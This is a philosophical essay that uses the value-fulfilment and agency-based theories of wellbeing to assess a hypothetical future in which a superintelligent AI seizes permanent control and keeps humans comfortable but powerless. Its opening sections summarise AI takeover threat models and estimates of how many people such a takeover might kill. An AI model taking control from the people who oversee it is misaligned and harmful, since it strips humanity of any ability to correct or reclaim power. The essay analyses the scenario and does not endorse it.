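# Value-fulfilment and agency-based theories of wellbeing, and how they judge a comfortable life without power

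## A comfortable life under an AI's control, and the theories that judge it

A theory of wellbeing is an account of what makes a life go well for the person living it. Two related theories base that account on what the person values. On Valerie Tiberius's value-fulfilment theory, a life goes well to the extent that the person fulfils appropriate values over time. On Jason Raibley's agential theory, a person fares well to the degree that they function robustly as an agent, which mainly means realising their values through their own activity. Both theories differ most sharply from older rivals over people who have every comfort but no power. Debates about the future of AI have produced a detailed example of such people.

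### The custody case

Suppose an AI far more capable than any human institution comes to run the world and treats people well. It keeps them safe and healthy, houses and feeds them generously, and supplies more entertainment than anyone could use. Nobody can remove it, overrule it or bargain with it, so people live well only as long as it keeps providing for them. Call this condition *custody* and the AI the *custodian*.

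Custody means that people rely on machines and cannot regain control from them. A town that hands its waterworks to an AI system and can take them back has only delegated a task. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026), an analysis of routes to catastrophe, uses the same criterion for permanent disempowerment. People must lose meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and permanently lose any realistic means of recovering it. They might remain numerous and prosperous throughout.

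The idea is more than half a century old. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, the journalist Brad Darrach (1970) asked why people could not simply unplug a computer that got out of hand. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, answered that switching off a system that defends a country or runs its economy is like cutting off the country's food supply. Once computers had control, he said, people might never get it back and would survive only as long as the computers allowed it: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Minsky also expected a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years, which was badly wrong. But the article also describes how life under AI control could be comfortable, since Minsky thought automation could free billions of people to spend most of their time as they liked.

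Vladimir Nesov set out the recent version of the argument in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, published in August 2025 on LessWrong, an internet forum with a long-running debate about AI risk. Nesov argues that the species now moving towards extinction are those that take a lot of resources to preserve, and that farm animals suffer because people want something from them. A superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, would need nothing from people and so would have no such reason to mistreat them. Once its advantage was overwhelming, it could keep them alive and well with very few of its resources. A slight concern for human welfare would then be enough, and Nesov thinks that training on human writing, or partly successful efforts to give AIs good values, might plausibly produce it. But AIs with so slight a concern would not share what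 is scarce even for them. About 4 billion galaxies lie within reach, and on this argument people would keep a tiny share, enough to live comfortably, while the AIs permanently took nearly everything else.

One commenter called this balance fragile because AIs that valued people a little less would let them die out, and AIs that valued them a little more would share power. The difference in the resources each outcome requires partly answers that objection. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive would probably take well under a billionth of the resources that AIs would eventually command. Giving people a real share of power might take a tenth, or a half. A wide range of concern for people, enough for the first but not the second, could therefore lead to something like custody.

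Whether AIs would have any such concern is much less certain. Greenblatt guesses that AIs which seized power against their developers' intentions would have at least a small motive to keep people alive in about 85 per cent of cases. One reader who found the outline of the reasoning sensible would not go above 10 to 15 per cent. Both figures rest mostly on judgement. Greenblatt also guesses that such a takeover would have a one-in-four chance of causing human extinction and would, in expectation, kill about half of the people now living. Those who survived might not live comfortably, since AIs with only a faint concern for human life might provide no more than a shelter on a ruined planet.

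Some people who build AI nevertheless expect custody. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes a man at one of the big AI companies who could see no future for humanity except rule by a superintelligence, hopefully a benevolent one, and who thought this much better than everyone dying. Teslo had lived in San Francisco for three weeks and had the impression that this attitude was common there. The odds of custody matter a great deal for policy but don't affect how well people would live under it.

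### Three degrees of powerlessness

Custody leaves open how much of a person's own life stays in that person's hands, and judgements of wellbeing change with the answer.

(a) Under *public powerlessness*, people have no say over the world's course but live their private lives as they like. They choose where to live, whom to marry and how to spend the day, and their choices take effect.

(b) In a *managed private life*, the custodian also picks the main options, so people still choose their homes, occupations and companions, but only from those it offers.

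(c) Under *futility*, people's efforts change nothing. A gardener plants and weeds, but the garden would have grown just the same without the work. Efforts can be futile even when a person has endless things to attempt, and someone with only three options may still achieve something real with one of them.

Public powerlessness is the kind most like ordinary life today. *Levels of Doom*, an earlier post by Nesov, observes that many people already feel both disempowered and all right. A single voter in a large country has almost no effect on its course. But under an AI's control, voters have no effect even when they act together, and they can never change that.

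The argument from cost also supports this mildest degree. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)*, makes the same argument and adds that depriving people of autonomy would serve no purpose and save the AIs nothing. That seems right for an AI that is nearly indifferent to people, but it is less convincing for one that cares a great deal about their safety. Another participant pictured excessively zealous caretakers like those in the film *WALL-E*, and such caretakers would have a motive to manage people's private lives.

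*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarises a related division by the philosopher Adam Bales. He distinguishes domination, where AIs actively exercise power over people; incapacitation, where AIs undermine people's power to acquire desirable things; and disenfranchisement, where AIs play the key role in determining humanity's future. Public powerlessness is roughly disenfranchisement on its own. Incapacitation takes an odd form under custody, because people lose the power to get things for themselves but still receive them. Bales sorts the ways people could lose power, whereas the three degrees measure how far the loss reaches into one person's life.

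People's feelings are a poor guide to how much power an AI has over them. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) lists twelve futures from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. A "protector god" intervenes only in ways that preserve people's feeling of control, and hides so well that many doubt it exists. A "benevolent dictator" openly enforces strict rules, and most people approve. A "zookeeper" keeps some humans, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. The AI is overwhelmingly powerful in all three, but only the zookeeper's humans are miserable about it, so they fall outside the custody case, which concerns people who are comfortable.

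### What wellbeing is

Wellbeing, or welfare, is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* emphasizes the words "good for". For example, the serenity of a Vermeer painting is a kind of goodness, but it is not good for the painting.

Custody raises several other questions that are easy to confuse with the question of wellbeing, the most obvious being whether the people in custody are free. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that even a kind owner's pets are unfree. Someone could accept that and still doubt that the pets fare badly.

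Wellbeing is also distinct from morality. In *Happiness and Well-Being*, Heathwood imagines Korva, a student who becomes convinced that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong. If she gives it up, she will enjoy her meals less, grow distant from her friends and lose some of her health, whereas if she carries on, she will live contentedly and rarely think about it. If the moral argument is sound, the vegetarian life is morally better, but the meat-eating life is better for Korva. Similarly, an AI might do a great wrong by taking control, but that would not settle how well people live afterwards. A meaningful life can also differ from one high in wellbeing, since a person may make their life more meaningful by supporting a good cause at the expense of their own wellbeing.

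Much of the alarm about disempowerment concerns none of these. Nesov mainly objects that humanity would lose almost all of the reachable universe. That could be an immense loss to the future without taking anything away from someone who lives happily in one town for eighty years.

Philosophers of wellbeing also separate what is good for a person in itself from what is good only for its effects. Heathwood tests for this by imagining that someone gets a thing without its usual accompaniments, such as a lottery win followed immediately by the loss of every penny, and asking whether the person still benefits. We can use custody to test power in the same way, on a large scale. Control over one's circumstances normally helps to secure food, safety and health. Under custody people have these goods without the control, so any remaining loss must come from something other than a lack of them.

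### The standard theories, and what makes a theory subjectivist

*Hedonism* is the theory that wellbeing consists only in pleasure and the absence of pain. A hedonist judges life under an AI's control by how it feels, and cares who provides the good feelings only if that changes them.

According to the *desire theory*, a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. It is not enough for them to believe they have got it, because someone who wants to write a great novel wants to actually write one, not just have the experience of writing one.

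According to *life-satisfaction theories*, a person's wellbeing depends on how well they judge their life to be going. *Life satisfaction and its discontents* (2025) notes that the view is popular in the social sciences, where researchers ask people to rate the quality of their lives.

*Objective-list theories* hold that certain things, such as knowledge or friendship, benefit people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Autonomy, which means living one's own life in an informed and reflective way, is a candidate for the list. A theorist who includes it can count its loss as a harm even to someone who does not miss it.

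*Subjectivism* is the family of theories on which what is good for a person depends on that person's own attitudes. Heathwood (2014), in *Subjective theories of well-being*, counts a theory as subjectivist if it implies that a thing is good in itself for someone if and only if either that person has a favourable attitude towards it, such as wanting, liking or valuing it, or the thing itself involves such an attitude. The second condition covers goods like happiness, because being happy about one's job is already a favourable attitude, even in someone who never thinks about their own happiness. By this test, the desire theory and life-satisfaction theories are subjectivist, while objective-list theories are not. Hedonism is subjectivist if pleasure consists in liking or wanting an experience, but not if pleasure is simply a kind of sensation.

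The main attraction of subjectivism is the idea that nothing can benefit a person who does not care about it at all. Heathwood gives the example of Henry, who reads that knowledge is one of the basic goods of life, so he learns a vast amount about insects, but finds that he does not care about any of it and never will. Many people judge that Henry has gained nothing.

The main difficulty is that people can be pleased with very little. Heathwood reports a case from Thomas Nagel in which a brain injury reduces an intelligent man to the condition of a contented infant, and a custodian satisfies his few remaining desires. Nagel thinks most people would regard this as a misfortune for the man himself, even though the man does not mind it. Some subjectivists reply that such a life can be good for the person living it, even if it is not admirable. The case is only partly like life in an AI's custody,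 because Nagel's man has lost the capacities he would need to object, while people in custody keep theirs.

Tiberius and Raibley both start from what the person values, so applying either theory to custody requires a particular person with particular values.

### Ana

Ana is an imaginary water engineer who values her family, her work keeping the town's water safe, a share in governing the town, playing music, and comfort. *Valuing* something here means having a stable pattern of wanting it, having feelings about it, and judging that it matters to how one's life goes. Ana, for example, wants to do her water work, takes pride in it, worries when a water test shows a problem, and thinks the work is a good use of her life.

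Once custody begins, the custodian runs the waterworks and governs the town without her. Her house is warm, her family is healthy and her days are free. At first she holds all five values as firmly as before, but how far she can act on them depends on the degree of powerlessness.

| What Ana values | Public powerlessness | Managed private life | Futility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | She and her family decide how and where they live. | They choose among homes, schools and routines that the custodian has selected. | Whatever she does for them, the custodian brings about the same result. |
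| Safe water for the town | She can study water privately, with no part in the town's supply. | She can study it if the custodian offers that pastime. | She can take samples and write reports, and the water stays exactly as safe. |
| A share in governing | She has none. | She has none. | She can speak and vote, and the custodian does what it would have done anyway. |
| Music | She plays what she likes with whom she likes. | The custodian picks the instruments, teachers and partners on offer. | She plays, and the custodian adjusts the sound so that practice makes no difference. |
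| Comfort | She has it in full. | She has it in full. | She has it in full. |

The music row suggests that complete futility is hard to picture. If Ana practises, her playing improves, and a custodian could cancel the improvement only by correcting every note before anyone heard it. People are more likely to face futility in one part of life at a time. Ana faces it with the town's water even under public powerlessness, since she could test the supply every morning for the rest of her life without making anyone's water safer.

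## Wellbeing as fulfilling what one values

Under custody, Ana can still act on some of her values but not on others. How much this harms her depends on what valuing is, which values count towards wellbeing, and what it takes to fulfil one. Tiberius answers these questions in *How Theories of Well-Being Can Help Us Help* (2014) and develops the theory at greater length in her book *Well-Being as Value Fulfillment* (2018).

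She begins with a trade-off between two demands, that wellbeing be worth aiming at and that it be something the particular person has reason to care about. The desire theory easily meets the second demand, but if a man who wants only money and power gets both, one can still ask whether they do him any good. Objective-list theories have the opposite trouble, because a person may have no interest in anything on the list.

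On one well-known compromise, what is good for a person is what they would want if they were rational and knew all the facts. Tiberius and other philosophers have criticised this view. Someone who knew from the inside what every possible life was like would be so unlike the original person that it is unclear why the informed person's preferences should determine what is good for the original one. Tiberius appeals instead to an ideal life, in which a person does well over the long term by the standard of what they care about.

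### What valuing involves

The wanting, feeling and judging that make up valuing normally work together. In Tiberius's example, a woman who values being a parent makes plans that include her child, enjoys the child's company and is disappointed when she misses a ballet recital. When she judges how well her life is going, she considers how she is doing as a parent.

Valuing something is more than wanting or liking it. A smoker may badly want a cigarette and still think that life would be better without smoking. Most people like hot baths, but few plan their year around them or think that a week without one has gone badly. Values also tend to last longer than preferences, and people expect to have reasons for them. It is fair to ask a friend why he cares about fame above everything else, but nobody has to explain why they prefer pistachio ice cream.

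Tiberius builds her theory on values because of these features. People already use their values to plan their lives and to judge how they are doing, so they have an obvious reason to care about wellbeing if it consists in fulfilling those values. Because people also hold values to standards, it makes sense to say that someone has gone wrong in what they value.

The value-fulfilment theory also avoids a paradox that faces the desire theory. Suppose a man wants above all to be badly off. If his life goes badly, he has what he most wants, so on the desire theory it goes well. But if it goes well, he lacks what he most wants, so it goes badly. In *A new paradox for well-being subjectivism*, Davies (2023) raises a further paradox for subjectivists, but counts escaping this one as an advantage of views like Tiberius's. The man may want to be badly off, but he does not think that being badly off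 makes his life go well, so he does not value it in the relevant sense.

A person's emotions, desires and judgements do not always match. Someone who calls opera important, but never goes and would not mind if every opera house closed, hardly values it. A man may describe his job as just a pay cheque and then grieve for months after losing it, which suggests that he valued the work more than he knew. People value different things, though Tiberius thinks that almost everyone values health, happiness, friendship, family and meaningful work. Most of Ana's values are ordinary by that measure, but many of her neighbours might lack her wish for a share in governing.

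### Which values count

People sometimes value things that are bad for them, so Tiberius restricts the theory to *appropriate* values. A value is appropriate if it meets three conditions:

1. It suits the person's emotions and desires.
2. The person endorses it on reflection, as something that makes their life go well.
3. The person can fulfil it together with their other values over time.

If a man became a lawyer because law is respectable, but he dreads every morning at the office, his value fails the first condition. If someone lives for revenge, but is ashamed of it whenever they think clearly, their value fails the second.

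Tiberius illustrates the third condition with Joe, a gay evangelical Christian whose church completely rejects his sexuality. If Joe cares deeply about both his church and having a satisfying romantic relationship, he cannot fulfil both values well. The third condition shows that Joe has a problem, but not that he should leave his church, because the solution depends on facts about him. Tiberius says that, as his friend, she would probably try to talk him into joining a different church, but she is not sure that this would help him. He might never stop believing that living as a gay man leads to damnation, or he might not care much about romance.

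In *Five quick questions for philosopher Valerie Tiberius*, a University of Minnesota Alumni Association interview, Tiberius describes appropriate values as harmonious. Someone who values their marriage in this way wants it to continue, feels good when it is going well and sad when something threatens it, and judges it to be a good thing in their life. Few people's values are all harmonious, and she treats complete harmony as an ideal to work towards. Values can therefore be more or less appropriate. Fulfilling even a poorly chosen value usually brings some pleasure and a sense of accomplishment, so it is seldom worthless to the person.

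### What counts as fulfilling a value

Fulfilling a value means both meeting the standards that come with it and continuing to think that those standards matter to how well one's life goes.

The standards vary with the value. Some concern results, such as winning a case or raising a healthy child, and others concern a person's attitudes or character, such as being a loyal friend. For most values, whether a person meets the standards does not depend on whether they believe they do. A husband who values an honest marriage does not have one if his wife is deceiving him, however happy he is. Or suppose the custodian makes every decision itself but stages a town council that appears to follow Ana's votes. Ana would wrongly believe that she had a share in governing. Tiberius and the desire theorist would both count this as a loss for her, but a hedonist or a life-satisfaction theorist would not,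 as long as she never found out.

People also set different standards for the same value. One person may think valuing music means playing an instrument at a high level, and another that it means appreciating other people's performances. In the Alumni Association's interview, Tiberius suggests that a player who can no longer perform at that level might do well to adopt a different standard. She thinks people rarely change the basic things that matter to them, but can change how those things matter as they age and their circumstances change.

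The second half of the definition requires the person to go on caring. A woman might set out at twenty-five to become a judge, stop caring about the law at forty, and get the job at forty-five. She would have met the standard, but it would no longer mean anything to her, so her success would do little for her wellbeing. Tiberius concludes that people need fairly stable attitudes to succeed at what matters to them. She adds that attitudes can be too stable, as when someone clings to a hopeless ambition, and that it is hard to say in general how much stability is right.

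### Adding up a life

The theory concerns how much people fulfil their values over a life, and Tiberius gives no formula for the total. Values are connected, so it would be misleading to score each one by how fully the person fulfils it, multiply by its importance and add up the results. People value some things mainly as a means to others, as a runner may value marathons for the sake of health. They value other things as part of something broader, as Ana may value playing the piano as her way of valuing music. A simple sum would count her playing twice. Some values are also more central than others because much else depends on them. Someone who loses their health, for example, may find it harder to work, travel and look after their children.

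Tiberius uses the case of Bob to show that more of one value is not always better. Bob cares most about meaningful work and family life, but he does not have enough time to pursue both fully. If both really matter to him, he may well get more fulfilment overall by achieving each to a lesser degree than by quitting his job for his family or leaving his family for his career. He would also be unlikely to make much progress on one after giving up the other entirely. Working all the time often brings little further progress, his health would probably suffer without close relationships, and he would enjoy life less if he spent all of it in one way.

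We can't compare Bob's options exactly, because a friendship or a career is too large and varied to measure in small increments. The same values can also fit together in several ways. Tiberius therefore thinks that a person has several possible lives that are roughly equally fulfilling, rather than a single best one. For example, a young woman who values meaningful work might do about equally well as a teacher, a doctor or a baker.

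Her choices then change the set. After twenty years as a lawyer she can still retrain as a doctor, but she can no longer expect as much fulfilment from medicine as she could have at the start. Parenthood changes the set even more. Someone without children may have many good lives open to them that don't involve becoming a parent. Once they have a child, nearly all their best lives are ones in which the child is healthy and happy and they enjoy being a parent.

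So the theory supports only rough comparisons. One could use it to argue that losing all say in public life seriously harms Ana, but not to calculate whether a slightly larger house would make up for having a little less say.

Tiberius defines the best life as the one with the most fulfilment available to a person, given their personality and environment, and her third condition requires that a person can actually fulfil their values. If custody means that Ana can never share in governing again, that value seems to become inappropriate for her. Custody can still make her worse off, because the best life left to her may contain much less fulfilment than the best life she could have had. Similarly, a pianist who loses a hand may do best to give up the piano, yet still have a much less fulfilling life than the best one available before the accident. Whether this is true of Ana depends on what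 else she could come to care about, and how deeply.

Taking the whole life into account is also meant to make room for self-sacrifice. Tiberius imagines Dahlia, who gives all her time and money to fighting climate change at the expense of everything else she cares about. If wellbeing were getting what one values most at the moment, Dahlia would be giving up nothing. On Tiberius's theory, she may be giving up a life with more fulfilment, but only if such a life was available to her. If her conscience would have ruined any other life, devotion to the cause was the best life she could have had, and she sacrificed no wellbeing. Some people admired for their sacrifices may be in that position.

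### Being wrong about one's own good

Most subjectivists allow that people make mistakes about how to get what they value. Tiberius also wants to allow for mistakes about what to value, without judging people by standards they do not share. Her main example is a person with anorexia nervosa who values being thin above all else. Tiberius argues that valuing thinness so highly conflicts with the person's physical and mental health, and even with staying alive, which is necessary for fulfilling any value. It is therefore a bad value by the standard of doing well over time at what one cares about. A critic with a list of objective goods would object instead that the list includes health but not thinness.

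The argument works best for someone who also cares about friends, work or music, all of which the illness damages. If a person cared only about thinness, a critic could instead appeal to how badly this value suits their emotions, or to what they could come to care about if they recovered. These are still facts about the person, but they are further from what the person now accepts.

Tiberius would let a helper set aside a person's values only if those values are truly harmful, the person could change, the two have a suitable relationship, and the helper is well placed to judge all this. Whether the relationship is suitable depends on trust, closeness, tact and how much of their lives the two share. Divorced partners, for example, may know each other better than anyone else does but be unable to advise each other because neither still assumes that the other means well. She would apply these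 conditions more strictly to more intrusive help.

The contented grass-counter is a harder case for the theory. John Rawls imagined an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. Many people feel that he is wasting his life, and Tiberius can ask whether he is. Perhaps he is sometimes lonely, or his health is failing because he neglects it, or he would find, if he tried something else, that counting had never suited him very well. At least one of these would be true of almost any real person.

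But suppose that counting suits his feelings, he endorses it on reflection, and it conflicts with nothing else he cares about. On Tiberius's theory his life can then go well for him. An objective-list theorist will say that a theory of wellbeing ought to find fault with such a life. The best reply is that friendships he did not care about seem as worthless to him as facts about insects were to Heathwood's Henry. Some of the unease about his life may also come from doubt that anyone could lack even a buried wish for company. The reply is less convincing for a contented slave, whose values may fit together only because the slave has had to live with oppression.

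### The strong-willed ascetic

A different objection concerns the role of emotion in the theory. A man might believe that a good life is one of fasting, poverty and solitude, though by nature he loves food and company and never stops missing them. He has a strong will, and for fifty years he lives exactly as he thinks he should. Does his life go well for him?

Tiberius gives more than one reason why conflict between feeling and judgement matters, and they lead to different answers about the ascetic. She holds that people are better at achieving their aims when their emotions, desires and judgements agree. If that were the only reason, harmony would matter only as a means to success, and the ascetic's life would go well because he has succeeded without it. That is hard to believe of someone who has fought his own nature for half a century. She also holds that people can learn from their feelings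 what they really care about. On that view, the ascetic's longing for company suggests that he values it. But if feelings always overrode judgement, wellbeing would seem to consist in satisfying one's emotional nature, and fulfilling one's values would matter only so far as they expressed that nature.

The best reply is that emotional fit is part of wellbeing but not all of it. Tiberius holds that appropriate values must suit a person's emotions, and that fulfilling them includes continuing to feel positively about what one values. The ascetic therefore falls short even if his misery never weakens his resolve. Emotional satisfaction is not enough on its own, because a person could feel wonderful about a marriage or a career and still be failing at it.

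A psychological version of the theory, which Tiberius wrote with the psychologist Colin DeYoung in 2022, makes this reply more explicit. It combines her theory with his account of personality, and both treat a person as a goal-seeking system. On a cybernetic account like theirs, such a system compares its present state with its goals and acts to close the gap. Wellbeing is then the effective pursuit of values that do not conflict and that suit the person "emotionally, motivationally, and cognitively", as Tiberius summarises the paper in *Books & Papers*, the annotated list of her publications. The ascetic pursues his values effectively, but they do not suit him emotionally. He also loves company, so he fails to meet one of his goals throughout those fifty years. In a later chapter written with Tiberius, Raibley likewise treats wholehearted valuing as "directly good for you", as quoted in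 the University of Kansas' *New philosophical theory of personal well-being introduced in latest 'Oxford Handbook'* (2026).

In *A psychological-enriched version of Tiberius’ value-fulfillment theory of wellbeing*, Fabian (2022) draws on several theories of the self to explain how emotions, motives and beliefs fit together when people pursue their goals. One is self-determination theory, which distinguishes goals that people accept as their own from goals they pursue out of guilt or pressure. Another is self-discrepancy theory, which concerns the distress people feel when they fall short of who they want to be or think they ought to be. Fabian also uses research on how people stake their self-worth on success in particular areas.

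These distinctions let us separate two kinds of ascetic. The first fasts because he despises himself whenever he enjoys a meal. The second finds deep joy in prayer and accepts hunger for its sake. Both have strong wills, but the second man's emotions largely support the way he lives, so it is much easier to believe that his life goes well. The original example seemed puzzling partly because it did not specify which kind of ascetic it was about. Fabian also aims to explain how people identify and refine the values that suit them, which would give the first man a way to discover that his values do not suit him.

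Someone could still object that harmony is an outside standard, since the first ascetic cares about his principles and not about inner peace. Tiberius can answer that his longing for company is as much his own as his principles are. Counting it against the life he has chosen still judges that life only by his own attitudes, but takes in more of them. This seems right, but the drawback is that a person's considered judgement about their own good no longer settles what is good for them, even when they have thought hard and lived by it for decades.

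The demand for harmony can also go too far. An emigrant who loves two countries will always miss one of them, but she would not necessarily be better off loving only one. Some conflicts come from caring about several good things, and a person could remove them only by caring about fewer of them. It is more plausible to treat emotional fit as a matter of degree, as Tiberius does in calling harmony an ideal. On that view, the first ascetic's life goes worse than one that suited him would have, though it may still contain much that is worth having.

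The same reasoning applies if Ana decides that the custodian governs the town better than she ever could and that she ought not to mind her loss. If she still feels a pang whenever she walks past the old council chamber, her new opinion has not yet changed what she values.

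## Wellbeing as functioning well as an agent

Some of the standards Tiberius describes concern results, which can come about without the person's help, so she leaves open how far people must fulfil their values by their own efforts. In *Values, Agency, and Welfare*, Raibley (2013) makes those efforts central. He starts from a theory close to hers and revises it so that wellbeing consists in functioning well as an agent, meaning someone who sets goals and acts on them.

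### The episode view

Raibley begins with single episodes in a life. It is good in itself for people to realise one of their current values, whatever this leads to, as long as they know they are realising it and do so through their own activity. Failing at a current value is likewise bad for them in itself. Each episode is good or bad in proportion to how much the value matters to the person at the time, and a life goes well or badly mainly because of these episodes. Raibley says "mainly" because many people who hold such views also count pain and anxiety as bad in themselves.

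Suppose that before custody Ana repairs a failing pump in the morning and learns a new piano piece in the evening. If her work matters twice as much to her as music, the repair does her twice as much good as learning the piece, and failing at the repair would be twice as bad for her as failing to learn the piece. She would still benefit from the repair if a colleague helped, since Raibley requires only that people contribute something to the result.

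Raibley's account of valuing is close to Tiberius's but puts more weight on identification. People identify with an attitude when they take it to represent who they are and want to be, and treat it as justifying what they do. So a desire can be very strong without being a value. In *Well-Being and the Priority of Values*, Raibley (2010) discusses Derek Parfit's example of an addictive drug that feels neither pleasant nor unpleasant. The addict wakes every morning with an intense desire for another dose and always has one to hand. On a simple desire theory, the drug greatly improves the addict's life, because every day it creates a strong desire that the addict then satisfies. On Raibley's view, the doses do no direct good unless the addict identifies with wanting them.

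The episode view is modelled on the aim-achievement theories of T. M. Scanlon and Simon Keller, which tie wellbeing to success in one's aims. Raibley thinks that aims are only one kind of value. A man who values his brother can realise that value by looking after their relationship, even though doing so has no end point. Scanlon also holds that success benefits a person more when the aim is objectively worthwhile, whereas Raibley thinks the benefit depends instead on how much the person cares about the aim.

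### The apple, Lynn and Claudia

Raibley uses several cases to show that the episode view is incomplete. In the simplest, someone walking through a market sees a crate of apples, feels like eating one, and buys it. The apple surely does this person a little good, but the episode view implies that it does none, because eating apples is not among their values.

Lynn, a character from the philosopher Nomy Arpaly, discovers that she is a lesbian and is deeply disturbed by it. She regards her attraction to women as alien and never wants to act on it. Whenever she avoids a relationship with a woman, she succeeds at something she values, so on the episode view she benefits. Raibley thinks the opposite, that acting on the attitudes she identifies with harms her.

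In an example by Daniel Haybron, an attorney named Claudia wants wealth and status more than happiness, and her job at a prestigious firm has given her plenty of both. It has also made her anxious, short-tempered and mildly depressed. She could be happy as a teacher or a painter, and would find either worthwhile, but she would not accept an average income for any amount of happiness. Haybron stipulates that she has made no mistake of fact or reasoning. Raibley says only that Claudia's life does not go especially well, not that it goes badly overall. On the episode view it goes rather well, because she succeeds at what she cares about most.

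Raibley does not want to rely on the claim that Lynn and Claudia would give up these values if they knew all the facts, though it could be used to defend the episode view. A theory that required so much information would face Tiberius's objection to appealing to a fully informed version of the person.

### Being disposed to succeed

In Raibley's first revision, a person does well only if they realise their values and are stably disposed to do so, which means that they would still succeed if things went somewhat differently. This takes backup plans, abilities and resources. Most theories of wellbeing, by contrast, count only what actually happens. For a hedonist, a reckless man who enjoys himself through luck is doing just as well as a prudent man who enjoys himself equally.

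The traits that give people this disposition are then parts of wellbeing as well as means to it. Raibley's list includes physical and mental health, rationality, good judgement, optimism and happiness, meaning lasting good cheer and engagement with life. Including happiness helps to explain why, of two people who accomplish equally much, the one who enjoys it has the better life. Exactly which traits belong on the list is a question for empirical research. Raibley accepts that people with physical impairments can live very well, though he thinks that bodily damage is almost always bad in itself.

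This revision lets Raibley add to Tiberius's criticism of valuing thinness above all else. Anorexia destroys the strength and mobility that a person needs to pursue almost anything. On his theory, even someone who was lucky enough to avoid most of the suffering and sincerely approved of living this way would have a poor life.

Unpleasant emotions can also be part of functioning well. Fear and anger are appropriate when they move people to protect what they value, and grief can be an appropriate response to loss. Ana's anger at losing her say in the town would normally be appropriate too, because anger can drive people to win back what they have lost, but under custody it cannot do that. Raibley thinks that someone who meets one failure after another may do better to feel less sad than the situation would ordinarily warrant, and the same may be true of Ana.

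Raibley answers two objections to the idea that a disposition matters in itself. The first is that people want to be prudent only for the sake of what prudence brings them. He replies that people may want wellbeing for its own sake without wanting each part of it for its own sake. The second is that a self-interested person has no reason to care about things that never happen. He replies that we often don't know which of several possible futures will happen, and that the concept of wellbeing may reflect this uncertainty.

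His second answer is more convincing when we look forward than when we look back. Suppose a woman lives happily to ninety with a heart defect that could have killed her at any time but never caused a symptom. A doctor who found it when she was fifty would rightly say that she was not entirely well. After her death, it is much harder to see how the defect made her life worse. Stable dispositions therefore seem to matter more to how someone is doing now than to how good their life was as a whole.

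### A model of robust agency

The second revision changes how we assess a person. Choosing values and acting on them is already a way of exercising agency. If wellbeing depends on doing this successfully, Raibley reasons, it probably depends on functioning well as an agent in other respects too. He says that the first claim suggests the second but does not strictly prove it. He then proposes comparing people as a whole with a model of robust agency, which has these features:

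1. The person realises their values.
2. They are stably disposed to realise them, thanks to good health, suitable emotions and useful habits of thought and action.
3. Their values are coherent, so they can realise them together over time.
4. Their values respond to experience, which includes evidence about the world and about their own feelings.
5. Features of the life as a whole also count, such as its length.

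A person fares well to the degree that they resemble this model and badly to the degree that they depart from it. Something is directly good for them at a given time if having it at that time makes them resemble the model more closely. It is good for them overall if it brings their whole life closer to the model. Raibley assigns no weights to the model's features, so his theory, like Tiberius's, supports only rough comparisons.

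A hypothetical case shows what coherence adds. A campaigner spends ten years getting a dam built, then turns against dams for no particular reason and spends the next ten getting it pulled down. She succeeds each time at what she then values, so on the episode view her twenty years may go as well as those of someone who built two dams. On Raibley's model they go worse, because her values conflict over time and no evidence prompted the change.

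Atomists build up the value of a life from the values of its separate moments. Raibley, in *Atomism and Holism in the Theory of Personal Well-being*, expects them to reply that conflicting values are bad only because they usually lead to less success. Holists such as Raibley think the conflict makes a life worse even in the rare cases where it does not reduce the total. Many people will feel that the campaigner wasted much of her effort, which seems to support the holist. But an atomist who counted only lasting achievements could also say that much of her effort was wasted, since her second success wiped out the first.

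The length of a life is hard to fit into the model. Raibley's standard is a normal human lifespan, so someone who dies at thirty falls short however well they lived. Some philosophers have suggested an ideal length of about eighty-five years, but any figure seems arbitrary. If the custodian kept everyone healthy until 150, the normal lifespan would rise, but it would be odd to conclude that people who had died at eighty-five before custody had lived worse than anyone thought.

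The model sensibly implies that buying and eating the apple does the person a little good, because it is a small successful action, provided it does not clash with their values or distract from them. Addictive cravings often do both.

Raibley faults Lynn for holding values that do not respond to evidence. Avoiding women brings her relief at best and never joy, yet she does not reconsider. If her main fear is that friends and relatives will disapprove, she is also ignoring how many lesbians live happily and how many people would accept her. Raibley allows that a religious commitment would complicate the case, as it does for Tiberius's Joe.

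Claudia is a harder case. She keeps her values even though pursuing them makes her miserable, so in one way they do not respond to experience. But she may respond very well to changes in the market and in technology, and she may have learned to keep her moods from interfering with her work. She would then come fairly close to the model, a result Raibley finds unacceptable.

He therefore adds *harmony*. In a robust agent, drives and feelings conflict as little as possible with one another and with consciously held values. His reason is that conscious values could not guide a person's life on their own. Hunger gets people to eat, for example, and unconscious mental processes help them carry out their plans. Claudia's values conflict with her emotional nature, and on the revised theory this conflict is bad for her in itself.

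This gives a better answer about Claudia, but it also changes what functioning well means. Raibley needs harmony to matter even for people who are effective despite inner conflict, so it cannot matter only because such conflict makes people less effective.

### The joint theory of 2026

Raibley and Tiberius have since combined their approaches in "Value Fulfillment and the Prudential Good", a chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of Normative Ethics*. The prudential good is what is good for a person. According to the University of Kansas, which announced the chapter in April 2026, they propose that the most essential part of wellbeing is having values and realising them through one's own agency.

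Raibley told the university that people may spend the same money at a casino, on a status symbol or on a family holiday. Under hedonism or a preference theory, all three could be equally good for them, but he says even existing measures of wellbeing do not support this. Realising values over time takes a network of traits and skills, as well as good relationships with other people. Someone like Claudia may build up money and contacts but have no time to enjoy either. Raibley therefore advises people to choose values that suit their temperament, resources, background and culture.

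He also lists activities that psychologists have found rewarding in themselves, including spending time with family, gardening, sport, art, learning, playing an instrument and volunteering. He says a life with enough time for these is "really about as good as you can hope for". Under public powerlessness Ana could have plenty of time for nearly all of them, though volunteering might be difficult if the custodian had already met everyone's needs. By this informal standard, life under the mildest kind of custody could be quite good. Under futility she could fill her days with the same activities, but her efforts would achieve nothing.

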